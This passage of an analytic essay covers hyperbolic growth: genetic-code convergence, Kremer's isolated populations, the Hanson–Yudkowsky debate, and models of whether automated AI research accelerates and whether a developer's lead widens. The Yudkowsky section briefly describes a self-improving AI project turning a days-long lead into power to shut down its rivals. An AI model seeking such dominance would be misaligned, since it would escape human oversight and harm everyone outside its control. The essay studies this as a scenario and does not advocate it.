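Vetsigian and colleagues simulated this second mechanism with 80 populations that all began with the same random code for 64 codons and 20 amino acids. At each step the program chose one population and replaced 40% of its pattern of codon use with another's. It then tried reassigning single codons, accepted changes that did not lower fitness, and let mutation and selection adjust the genes to the new code. They fixed the number of populations, so none could drive out another.

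Without gene transfer, the codes drifted apart and got stuck at mediocre solutions. With transfer, they drifted apart at first, then converged until they were nearly identical and became much better at limiting the damage from errors. Convergence was certain only when the transferred fraction was above a threshold. The run shows that a shared standard can emerge without any competitor disappearing. It does not test competition between pools of innovations, because the number of populations was deliberately fixed to exclude it.

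Later simulations support the claim about universality more clearly than the claim about quality. In the 2018 study *Horizontal transfer of code fragments between protocells*, simulated early cells exchanged pieces of their codes, and a regular, nearly universal code emerged even without inheritance from parent to offspring. In the 2025 study *The Role of Mutations, Addition of Amino Acids*, exchanging codon assignments between codes lowered their fitness, and this effect was about two and a half times as strong as the benefit of letting codons change meaning more often.

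Gene exchange is the better-supported explanation. Biologists observe it in living bacteria and have traced it in ancient enzymes, whereas once-for-ever selection relies on a kind of molecule that nobody had made by the end of 2023. Both could also have played a part, if a hypercycle established the first crude translation system and gene exchange later brought its divergent descendants back to one code.

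## Isolated human populations as separate competitors

Human populations may have grown hyperbolically for most of history. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) compares five regions whose populations grew with almost no contact: the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Melting ice raised the seas around 10,000 BC and flooded the land bridges between these regions, which nearly ended contact until Columbus's voyage of 1492.

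### Why the largest region should pull ahead

An invention takes the same effort to make however many people use it, so if each person is equally likely to think of one, twice as many people produce new ideas twice as fast. Where food limits population, better technology allows more people to live. A population's per-person growth rate therefore rises in proportion to its size, giving a growth order of 2.

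Kremer limits this prediction to populations that can use only their own ideas. If technology can spread between countries, even after a long delay, a larger country need not grow faster. His example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but was richer because it could use technology from everywhere else.

For the isolated regions, Kremer assumed that all began with the same technology and the same population density, so that a region with more land also had more people. If d0 is the starting density, T the land area and k the rate constant, the density after a time t is

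d(t) = 1 / (1/d0 − k T t)

A larger T works like a larger starting population, and the ratio between two regions grows as it does for any two hyperbolic growers. If technology improved independently of population, land area would not affect population density.

Kremer set k so that the formula reproduced the Old World's density in 1500, and then calculated the others:

| Region | Land area (km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Density from the formula |
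|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 million | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 million | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 million | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 680 | 0 | 0 | not given |

By these figures, the Old World began with 2.2 times as many people as the Americas and had 29 times as many in 1500. Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and the elaborate calendars of the Aztecs and Maya, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. According to Kremer, Tasmanians lacked several mainland tools, including the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

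### How much five regions can show

Four inhabited regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so if population had no effect on technology, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 24. Including Flinders Island lowers it to 1 in 120. These odds overstate the evidence because they ignore other advantages of larger landmasses, which also have more climates and more wild species that people can domesticate. Jared Diamond, whose magazine article on Tasmania Kremer used, later explained Eurasia's lead largely by its domesticable plants and animals and by its east–west axis, along which crops could spread. Flinders Island adds little evidence, since drought or disease can wipe out a tiny population regardless of its technology.

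The size of the differences in population density is better evidence than the ranking of the regions. Mainland Australia has more than 100 times Tasmania's land but had a similar density, while the Old World has 11 times Australia's land and had more than 150 times its density. Hyperbolic growth would produce this pattern, because density in the small regions would have barely risen by the time growth in the largest became rapid. But more than half of Australia is desert, which also holds its density down. Tasmania's population is uncertain too, with colonists' estimates ranging from 2,000 or 3,000 up to 20,000. The highest estimate would make the island about 11 times as dense as the mainland, contrary to the prediction.

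The formula gives less than a sixth of the estimated density for the Americas. Kremer notes that his population figure for the Americas is at the low end of the range, so a higher one would widen the gap. He can raise the predicted density to about 0.2 by assuming that the world had 10 million people in 10,000 BC instead of 4 million and by treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region. The fit to the Old World is also delicate, because lowering k by 1% would cut its calculated density from 4.85 to 1.9.

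Kremer also cites Britain and Japan as partial cases. The sea separated Britain from the continent around 5500 BC, and immigrants brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC. Japan is a weaker example than he supposed, because its early hunter-gatherers made some of the oldest pottery known.

### What happened on contact

Until contact, these populations grew separately, like the replicators in free growth. European voyages then brought them into competition for the same land, and people from the largest region took most of it. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* describes Tasmanian society as surviving 10,000 years of isolation until its "abrupt destruction by the modern world". In the 1830s, colonists deported the surviving Tasmanians to Flinders Island.

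The outcome fits the theory that a lead built in isolation can decide a later contest. It does not show that technology was the cause, because European diseases killed a large part of the population of the Americas. It also does not test survival of the first, because nobody can rerun the contest with the starting sizes reversed. Contact gave the smaller societies access to Old World knowledge but exposed them to conquest at the same time, so they had little chance to use it.

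### Did Tasmania lose technology?

In Kremer's simplest equation, a small population's technology advances slowly but never declines. However, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that Tasmanian societies lost valuable skills over about 8,000 years, probably including how to make bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, barbed spears and boomerangs.

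His explanation starts from imperfect copying. Suppose that each of N learners imitates the most skilled person of the previous generation. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but copies vary, with a spread β, and a few turn out better than the original. The average skill then changes in each generation by

−α + β (0.577 + ln N)

A larger population has a better chance of producing an exceptional copy for the next generation to imitate, so skill improves only when the number of learners, N, is above e^(α/β − 0.577). The threshold is about 620 learners for an easy skill with α/β = 7 and about 4,550 for a harder one with α/β = 9. An isolated population of 4,000 would therefore keep improving the easy skill and gradually lose the hard one. The textbook chapter *Demography* stresses that, in this model, the same way of learning can preserve simple skills and destroy complex ones.

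The anthropologist Dwight Read objected that Tasmanian technology was adequate for local conditions, and that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on their environment and way of life than on their numbers. Henrich (2006) replied that he had written about tools because his readers were archaeologists, but that by "skill" he also meant knowledge. Some archaeologists still deny that population size explains past changes in cultural complexity, while defenders of the theory cite findings that link population size to linguistic complexity and rates of innovation.

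Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a loss. Bone tools are the clearest loss, since archaeologists have found them in older Tasmanian sites. If mainlanders invented or acquired a tool only after rising seas cut Tasmania off, Tasmanians never had it, and its absence shows only that isolation kept new ideas out. Tasmanians also seem to have invented a simple boat about 4,000 years ago. Kremer accepts that knowledge can decay, and that below some population size it could be lost faster than people invent, which could even lead to extinction, but he thinks this matters little for the world as a whole.

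### Regions that stayed in contact

Kremer also lists population estimates for Europe, China and India. These regions exchanged crops, tools and ideas, though often slowly. Between 200 BC and 1975 Europe's population grew 24-fold, China's 20-fold and India's 25-fold. China began with 1.6 times as many people as Europe and ended with 1.3 times as many.

If China and Europe had both grown hyperbolically at order 2 with the same rate constant, each using only its own ideas, Europe would have had only about 63 million people when China reached its 1975 figure of 835 million. Europe in fact had 635 million. The comparison is rough, since the three regions also had similar crops and suffered some of the same epidemics. Still, it suggests that populations diverge when their stocks of knowledge are separate, and that a shared stock speeds up growth for everyone who can use it while leaving their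 relative sizes much as they were.

### Hanson's argument from past transitions

The economist Robin Hanson used this condition to argue that the first to adopt each new way of growing gain less than the first adopters of the one before. In 2008 he debated the point with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected that a single self-improving AI could quickly outgrow the rest of the world, but Hanson thought this very unlikely.

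In *History of Transition Inequality* (2008), Hanson compared how much the pioneers of successive growth spurts displaced everyone else. The first humans with the key improvements to the brain displaced almost everyone else, and later waves out of Africa seem to have almost completely replaced earlier ones. Farmers gained less. In Europe, Africa and Bali, invading farmers contributed about 20–50% of the later population, and the rest descended from locals who learned to farm in time. Western Europeans, who started the industrial revolution, made up about 18% of the world's people in 1500. Hanson doubts that more than half of people today descend from them, which would mean their share grew no more than about 2.8-fold (his own figure is under 2.5).

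Hanson offered three reasons in *Outside View of Singularity*, posted the next day. Economies now double in fewer generations, so if followers take a fixed number of doublings to catch up, the pioneers have fewer generations in which to outbreed them. Better communication lets others copy a new method, whereas a useful gene can spread only through the descendants of those who carry it. Trade makes societies depend on one another, which makes it harder for one to displace its partners. Britain, for example, gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, but Western Europe gained more relative to outsiders. He expected the next transition to bring only moderate inequality.

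Three transitions are a small sample, and the result depends on counting descendants. Hanson acknowledges that Western Europe gained more in economic output, and Britain's rising share of world output would not show up in a count of descendants. His explanation, that the pioneers' advantage depends on how well knowledge spreads, is stronger than the trend. Tasmania's society collapsed in the nineteenth century, long after most people elsewhere had begun to borrow one another's methods, which fits his explanation well but fits poorly with a steady decline in the advantage over time.

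### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, objected to extending a trend after its causes have changed. He argued that all the transitions since the first humans took place among people with roughly the same brains, so they are weak evidence about minds that can redesign themselves. Hanson agreed that the pattern might not hold, and put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

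Yudkowsky's main counterexample was the split between the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees. In *Surprised by Brains*, he imagined a sceptic who wrongly expects chimpanzees to keep pace because they share about 95% of their genes with humans. In the comments, Hanson accepted the example but attributed it to the barrier between species, which stopped useful genes from crossing. Human innovations spread by imitation as well as by displacement, so for him the question was what would stop future innovations from spreading the same way.

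Yudkowsky answered that differences in design would stop them. An AI's improvements to its own code would be hard to transfer to an AI built differently, and even two copies of the same program would need a special language to exchange what they had learned. He noted that programmers in 2008 rarely reused what another program had learned. That part of his case is weaker now, because developers have converged on similar large neural networks and many routinely build on models that others have trained.

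Yudkowsky returned to the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) and accepted the mechanism Hanson relied on. He wrote that a leading country's discoveries soon cross its borders, which keeps it from pulling far ahead, and that China was then growing at about 8% a year against Australia's 3% because it could easily import existing knowledge. He described two extremes for AI. In one, a few secretive projects share nothing, and the first to begin rapid self-improvement turns a seven-day lead into one large enough to let it shut down its rivals. In the other, many similar AIs trade improvements, and none pulls far ahead.

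Yudkowsky also argued that very fast growth could make diffusion irrelevant. If a discovery let its finder reach overwhelming power within five seconds, no rival would be likely to find it in time. He called this extreme implausible, but it shows that Hanson's argument requires knowledge to spread faster than the leader can use its lead. A channel that was quick enough for farming or steam engines might be too slow for a competitor that grows much faster.

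Followers must also be able to use the technology that reaches them. Yudkowsky suggested that even if AIs pooled their improvements, humans would be like a country that cannot adopt any new technology, because better algorithms for machines would not run on human brains. Kremer similarly attributed Belgium's wealth in part to the skills and institutions that let it apply what others had invented.

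## AI research that speeds itself up: is the growth order above one?

In Kremer's account of hyperbolic growth, more people produce more ideas, and more ideas raise output, which supports more people. This loop no longer works because higher output no longer brings a larger population. AI could restore it, because a developer can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its computers allow. If those copies make AI more efficient, the same computers can run more of them.

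Whether the growth order is above 1 depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and on how heavily research relies on things other than thinking, such as experiments. Published estimates for research done entirely by AI range from below 1 to above 1. For the mix of human and AI research at developers in mid-2026, a rough calculation gives an order of about 0.6.

### From ideas to a growth order

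Suppose a developer's computers can run 1,000 copies of an AI system that does research as well as a person. If the copies find a way to do the same work with half the computation, the computers can run 2,000 copies, which then look for the next improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) divides this loop into two parts: better AI enlarges the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI. Older technologies have had such loops too. For example, better chips run better tools for designing chips.

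Algorithmic efficiency, A, is the quantity that grows. It rises as a given level of performance takes less computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests measuring it by the time it takes to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Better algorithms cut that time 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

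The economist Charles Jones proposed the usual equation for research output in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. At λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of human researchers stays constant, efficiency grows with order 1 − β, so any positive β keeps growth slower than exponential.

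AI changes L. If AI systems do all the research, their labour is the product of the computing power C that runs them and the efficiency with which they use it, so L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C constant, this is the growth equation with

p = 1 + λ − β

Growth is therefore hyperbolic when λ is greater than β. Ord points out that the model describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour rather than in its intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors cleverer.

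Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use the ratio r = λ/β instead. It is above 1 exactly when p is above 1, but the two numbers generally differ, because p = 1 + β(r − 1). An r of 2 means p = 1.5 if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, but only 1.25 if both are half as large. Ord uses r for the exponent itself, which is p here. The two uses of r are easy to confuse because both quantities have their threshold at 1.

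The ratio r is popular because steady growth is enough to estimate it. When efficiency A grows at a constant percentage rate, the gain from adding researchers exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of ideas. This happens when efficiency grows r times as fast as research effort, so r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. Steady growth doesn't determine λ and β separately, so p remains uncertain even when r is known. If r is 1.2 with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then p is 1.1 and each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before. The formula then reaches infinity after about 15 times the length of the first doubling. With the same r but λ = 1, p is 1.17 and the formula reaches infinity after about nine times the length of the first doubling.

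### Estimates of r

In *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) use a range of 0.83 to 1.3 for r in software research, taken from a 2024 study of chess engines and computer vision by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. They take r to be about 5 for computer chips and 0.32 for research in the economy as a whole, both from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Chip research has therefore yielded unusually large gains for the effort put in, while in most fields steady progress requires a rapidly growing number of researchers.

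Language models are more relevant to the question than chess engines, but the evidence on them is no firmer. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and their ranges included values both above and below 1. They gave a good deal of probability to values above 1 but considered their measures of research input and output very imperfect. Davidson and colleagues report a range of 1.2 to 1.8 from Ho and Whitfill for the leading AI companies, but preferred the older, more conservative figures, partly because the ratio method assumes steady growth and the AI industry has been booming.

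Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency rises. They assume that research effort triples each year, which fits growth of two- to threefold in staff and 3.3-fold in the world's AI chips. Dividing the logarithm of each estimate by the logarithm of 3 gives the r it implies:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
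| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 2.1 |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues use the middle row of the table. If research effort had only doubled each year, every r in the table would be 58% higher.

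Two recent disclosures could move the estimate of r in opposite directions. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power that runs AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. If that counts as research effort, effort has lately grown faster than threefold and r is lower. Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Analysts usually credit algorithms with whatever improvement the growth in computing power can't explain. If they have overestimated computing power by a growing margin, they have credited too little to algorithms, and r is higher.

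Even a good estimate of r from historical data would describe human researchers. Davidson and colleagues note that as a field recruits more people, their average quality may fall, which lowers the measured return. Copies of an AI system are all equally good, so r could be higher for them.

### Partial automation, chips and the wider economy

AI does not have to do all the research for the loop to matter. Suppose AI can do a fraction f of research tasks, people do the rest, and extra work on one task can make up for less on another. In the standard formula for this case, which economists call Cobb–Douglas, effective labour is (CA)^f H^(1−f), where H is the number of human researchers. The growth order becomes

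p = 1 + fλ − β

and growth is hyperbolic when f times r is above 1. If r is 1.3, AI must do more than 77% of the tasks. If r is 0.83, even complete automation is not enough.

Davidson and colleagues extend this to the whole economy by adding further loops. Better chips multiply AI labour, and higher output pays for more chips. Output and technology grow hyperbolically in their model if

f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A/α > 1

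Each f is the fraction of tasks that AI can do, in making goods and services (Y), software research (S), chip research (H) and other research (A). Each r is the return to research in that field, and α is labour's share of production, which they set at 0.6. With r_S at about 1, the condition becomes f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.53f_A > 1. If AI automates the same fraction of tasks in each of the chosen sectors, the thresholds are:

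| Sectors that AI helps to automate | Fraction of tasks needed for hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|
| Software research only | About 100% |
| Goods and services, and software research | 50% |
| Chip research only | 20% |
| Software and chip research | 17% |
| All four | 13% |

Automation has little effect on growth at first, but the effect becomes large as more tasks are automated. In the model with all four sectors, automating 8% of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate of output, and automating 13% makes growth hyperbolic.

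These thresholds are low largely because of the Cobb–Douglas assumption, under which explosive progress in a few tasks can make up for slow progress in the rest. Davidson and colleagues give the counterexample of an AI that can produce infinitely many left shoes, where total shoe output would still depend on the supply of right shoes. They also doubt that chip research will stay as rewarding as it has been, because transistors are approaching physical limits. Designing new chips also requires physical experiments that AI can't yet run without people. They therefore read their condition as a threshold for a temporary phase of faster-than-exponential growth. Chips and factories take time to build, so the software loop is the quickest for a single AI developer, although rising revenue already lets successful developers buy more computing power.

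### Fixed computing power and slow experiments

The derivation of p assumed that research needs only labour. AI research also needs experiments, many of them training runs on large numbers of chips. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on the final training of its models. Let research effort be L^s E^(1−s), where E is the computing power available for experiments and s is the weight of labour. If E is constant, the growth order is

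p = 1 + sλ − β

Now r must be above 1/s. For a company that spends its money efficiently, s equals labour's share of the research budget. By one estimate from 2024, salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If s is a third, r would have to be above 3, which is higher than any software estimate given above.

In the formula, labour can still partly replace experiments. If labour can't replace them at all, additional AI researchers contribute nothing once all the computing power is in use. Then s falls to zero and p to 1 − β, the order for a fixed human workforce. With β = 1, efficiency would rise linearly. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power to estimate how far each can replace the other, but their results were inconclusive.

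Better algorithms might weaken this bottleneck, because they also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If doubling A also doubled the number of useful experiments that the same chips could run, effort would again rise in proportion to A and the order would return to 1 + λ − β. This works only if researchers can learn what they need to know about large models from small runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues cast doubt on that, finding that algorithmic progress has mostly occurred at large scale, as the first two rows of the table of r estimates show. Some improvements bring gains only when models are large, so a developer whose computing power stopped growing might find new algorithms without being able to benefit from them.

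The order can also fall as the process continues. Suppose training has two parts that use equal amounts of computation, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced that part's computation to zero, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little computation, as when engineers make a finished model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model, where checking requires training that uses a lot of computation. A measured order above 1 over a few doublings would therefore be weak evidence that the acceleration will last.

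### Why a loop that takes time has no singularity

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so each small gain in efficiency immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, an improvement has to be built into a new model or tool before it helps, and training a model can take months. Ord calls the length of one improvement cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

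Take order 2 with A starting at 1 and k = 1. The continuous equation reaches infinity at t = 1. If each gain takes one unit of time to come into use, the rule becomes

A(n+1) = A(n) + A(n)²

and A runs through 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is roughly doubly exponential and overtakes every exponential, yet at t = 1, where the smooth formula is infinite, A is only 2. No finite date ever brings infinity, because only finitely many steps fit before it and each step adds a finite amount. The same is true of any loop whose generation time has a minimum length, however fast each step multiplies A.

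Ord proves that a singularity requires generation times to shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, and A to grow without limit over infinitely many steps. A process that adds the same amount to A at every step can reach infinity if the steps take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, because infinitely many of them fit into one unit of time. If the steps take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum is infinite and there is no singularity, even if A grows enormously at every step.

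In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions. If AI researchers running on computers keep doubling the speed of those computers, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes two years, infinitely many doublings take four years in total. Ord thinks generation times can't approach zero in practice. A successor to the most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, better pretraining takes months, and changes to the software that surrounds a model take seconds. The fastest changes affect only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so the possible improvements would soon run out.

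He considers a sequence of four phases plausible. AI capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth is exponential again, but much faster. Eventually capability levels off. During the second phase, an observer would measure a growth order above 1, and a hyperbola might fit well, but the growth rate would stop rising before the date at which the hyperbola reaches infinity.

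In the continuous equations, growth between exponential and hyperbolic seemed a curiosity because it needs a law such as dx/dt = x log x. Ord suggests that such a law could arise if AI researchers benefited weakly from one another's work, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, but duplicated work or harder ideas could easily cancel the effect. If each generation takes some minimum time, this intermediate growth becomes the normal result whenever returns are increasing. For example, if A's monthly growth rate rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by 10 points a month, A would outgrow every exponential without ever reaching a singularity.

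Whether the growth order is above one matters less for safety than it may seem. Ord notes that research running ten times as fast as human research would bring a decade of progress each year, even if the growth curve kept the same shape.

### Capability has no agreed unit

Algorithmic efficiency has a natural unit, since one can count how much computation a task takes. Claims about AI progress usually concern capability instead, and a growth order in capability depends on the yardstick. Suppose x grows with order p and an analyst measures y = x^a, with a positive. Then

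dy/dt = a x^(a−1) · k x^p = a k y^(1+(p−1)/a)

so y has order 1 + (p − 1)/a. If p is 1.2, the square of x has order 1.1 and its square root has order 1.4. The number changes, but it stays on the same side of 1, so analysts who disagree about the power still agree about whether growth is hyperbolic.

They may disagree if one of them takes a logarithm. When y = ln x,

dy/dt = k e^((p−1)y)

At p = 1, x grows exponentially and its logarithm, y, rises in a straight line, which is growth of order 0. When p is above 1, y accelerates, and its local order is (p − 1)y. For p = 1.1, that order exceeds 1 only after y passes 10, when x is above 22,000. Until then, an analyst who fitted a power law to y would report an order below 1, even though x is heading for a singularity. The growth order of chess programs also depends on the scale used. Their ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, but a rating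 is the logarithm of a player's strength, as measured by the odds of winning, so their strength has grown roughly exponentially.

A quantity and its logarithm go to infinity at the same time, so a singularity has the same date on both scales. Other changes of scale can remove a singularity. For example, if a system's average time between mistakes goes to infinity, its reliability only reaches 100%. Ord gives a similar warning about the time horizon, which the research organisation METR uses to rate models by the length, in hours of human work, of the tasks they can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but an AI system could have that and still lack other abilities, such as learning quickly from few examples.

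Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, where one extra unit always means the same amount. Each benchmark measures something related to capability, so the shape of its curve may come from the test as much as from the AI. If he is right, a statement such as "capability is growing exponentially" has no definite meaning unless it names the measure.

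Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines, hyperbolas and other curves to four measures of AI capabilities and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of them showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new method can speed up progress once without any feedback loop, so the result doesn't show that p is above 1.

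In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common yardstick for AI developers. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 5 is like choosing among five equally likely options. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) used figures OpenAI published for 13 models to calculate that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

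This change is striking, but it doesn't measure the growth order. The test used only one kind of text, OpenAI's own code, and perplexity falls with larger training runs as well as with better algorithms. Perplexity also has a floor, because some of any text is unpredictable, so it cannot track unlimited growth in ability. Kaplan adds that it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code.

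### How strong the loop is now

The unit used for capability doesn't matter if one follows the whole loop, from efficiency to capability to research effort and back to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of these links, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Across models, doubling training computation adds about 4.5 points to the index, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. If r is 1, the loop sustains its own acceleration when each point adds at least 15% to research effort. Rescaling the index would change the points per doubling and the percentage per point in opposite directions, so their product would stay the same.

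In their rough calculation, the actual figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. The loop therefore has 0.56 of the strength it needs. If λ and β are both 1, the growth order is also 0.56, and progress would slow if developers stopped adding staff and computing power.

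As an average, the figure is more likely too high than too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is an overestimate, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2–4% per point. But the recent effect per point could be larger than the average over all 16 points. If the first seven points had added nothing and the last nine had produced the whole gain, the recent effect would already be at the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to have risen, as it did in the past. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

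Another way to estimate how much one more index point adds to total research effort suggests a more demanding test. Older estimates imply that the extra point is worth as much as running 15–30% more copies of the AI. Multiplying this percentage by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers gives the effect on total research effort. For that effect to reach 15%, the share would have to be at least half. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this share in September 2026.

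The company's own measurements since then show rapid but uneven progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how often its agents complete, without help, research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October they completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that researchers gave them, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users as much as $23,000.

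The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If these kinds of work depend on one another, the weaker one limits overall progress, and the average overstates how far the loop has closed. Researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, presumably avoiding those they expected AI to fail, so the 46% is not the fraction f in the formula for partial automation. Even if it were, r would have to be above 2.2 for the growth order to exceed 1. OpenAI says that humans "are still central to AI development".

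The other main uncertainty is whether software can keep improving without ever more computing power, and Anthropic's evidence bears on this. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. This strengthens the case for the software loop, because the gains came mainly from the kind of work that AI could take over. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If that is because experiments are scarcer than ideas, labour has a small weight in research effort, and the growth of a developer with a fixed supply of chips would stay below order 1 even after it automated all its researchers.

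## Rival AI developers: does a lead widen or close?

Even if AI research grows with an order above 1, the leading developer may not pull away, because rivals read its papers, hire its staff and train their own models on the output of its products. Its lead grows only if compounding widens it faster than imitation shrinks it.

### A test for a small lead

Let x1 and x2 be the capabilities of a leader and a follower with the same rate constant k and growth order p, and let G = ln(x1/x2) be the logarithm of the capability gap. If imitation closes G at a proportional rate δ, then

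dG/dt = k x1^(p−1) − k x2^(p−1) − δG

While G is small, the first two terms differ by about (p−1)gG, where g is the proportional growth rate that the two developers roughly share. This gives

dG/dt ≈ [(p−1)g − δ] G

The lead widens if (p−1)g is greater than δ and closes if it is smaller. The condition is easier to read as a pair of times. Imitation alone would halve G in a fixed time, and the lead widens only if that halving time is longer than the doubling time of capability divided by p − 1:

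| Growth order p | Halving time above which a lead widens, if capability doubles every 6 months | The same, if capability doubles every 1.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5 years | 15 months |
| 1.2 | 2.5 years | 7.5 months |
| 1.5 | 1 year | 3 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 1.5 months |

These figures only illustrate the test, because estimates of p for AI research range from below 1 to above it.

For a small lead, the time lag is G/g. As capability grows, g rises at the rate (p−1)g. The growth rate of G contains the same term, so the two cancel and the lag shrinks at the imitation rate δ for any growth order p. When there is no imitation, the lag stays constant, as it does for any two separate growers on the same curve. Imitation can therefore shorten a lead in months even while the lead grows in capability.

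A capability gap that has been closing for two years can widen again. Suppose a leader starts three months ahead, capability initially doubles every six months, p is 1.2, and imitation halves a lead in a year. The leader's capability is at first 1.41 times the follower's. After 2.2 years the ratio has fallen to 1.21 and the time lag to 20 days. By then capability doubles every 2.4 months, and compounding starts to widen the ratio faster than imitation narrows it. A year later the ratio is back at 1.41, although the time lag is only 10 days.

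That reversal happens only if imitation keeps its old pace while research accelerates. AI may speed up imitation too, for instance by working out a rival's method from the rival's published results. If δ rises in proportion to g, the threshold for p stays the same however large g becomes. In the example, δ starts at half of g, so a lead would then widen only if p were above 1.5.

### When every developer draws on the same knowledge

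The opposite extreme from a secretive leader is a field in which every advance becomes common property. Each developer's growth rate then depends on the pooled stock of knowledge K, and on nothing of its own:

dx_i/dt = f(K) x_i

Every developer has the same proportional growth rate f(K), where K is the pool, so the ratios between developers never change, whatever the function f. Suppose two developers have capabilities of 60 and 40, the pool is their total, and f(K) is proportional to K. The total then grows with order 2, meaning at a rate proportional to its square. If the formula reaches infinity after 12 months, the follower needs four months to reach the leader's starting level of 60. When the total has grown tenfold, the leader is at 600 and the follower at 400, and the follower needs 12 days to reach 600.

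Under pooled growth, therefore, the ratio stays constant while the time lag collapses, the reverse of separate growth with p above 1.

Real AI developers share only some of what they need. Any developer can use published ideas, but a chip in one company's data centre is not available to another, so two developers with identical knowledge can still diverge if one can afford far more computing power.

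### How long a takeoff lasts

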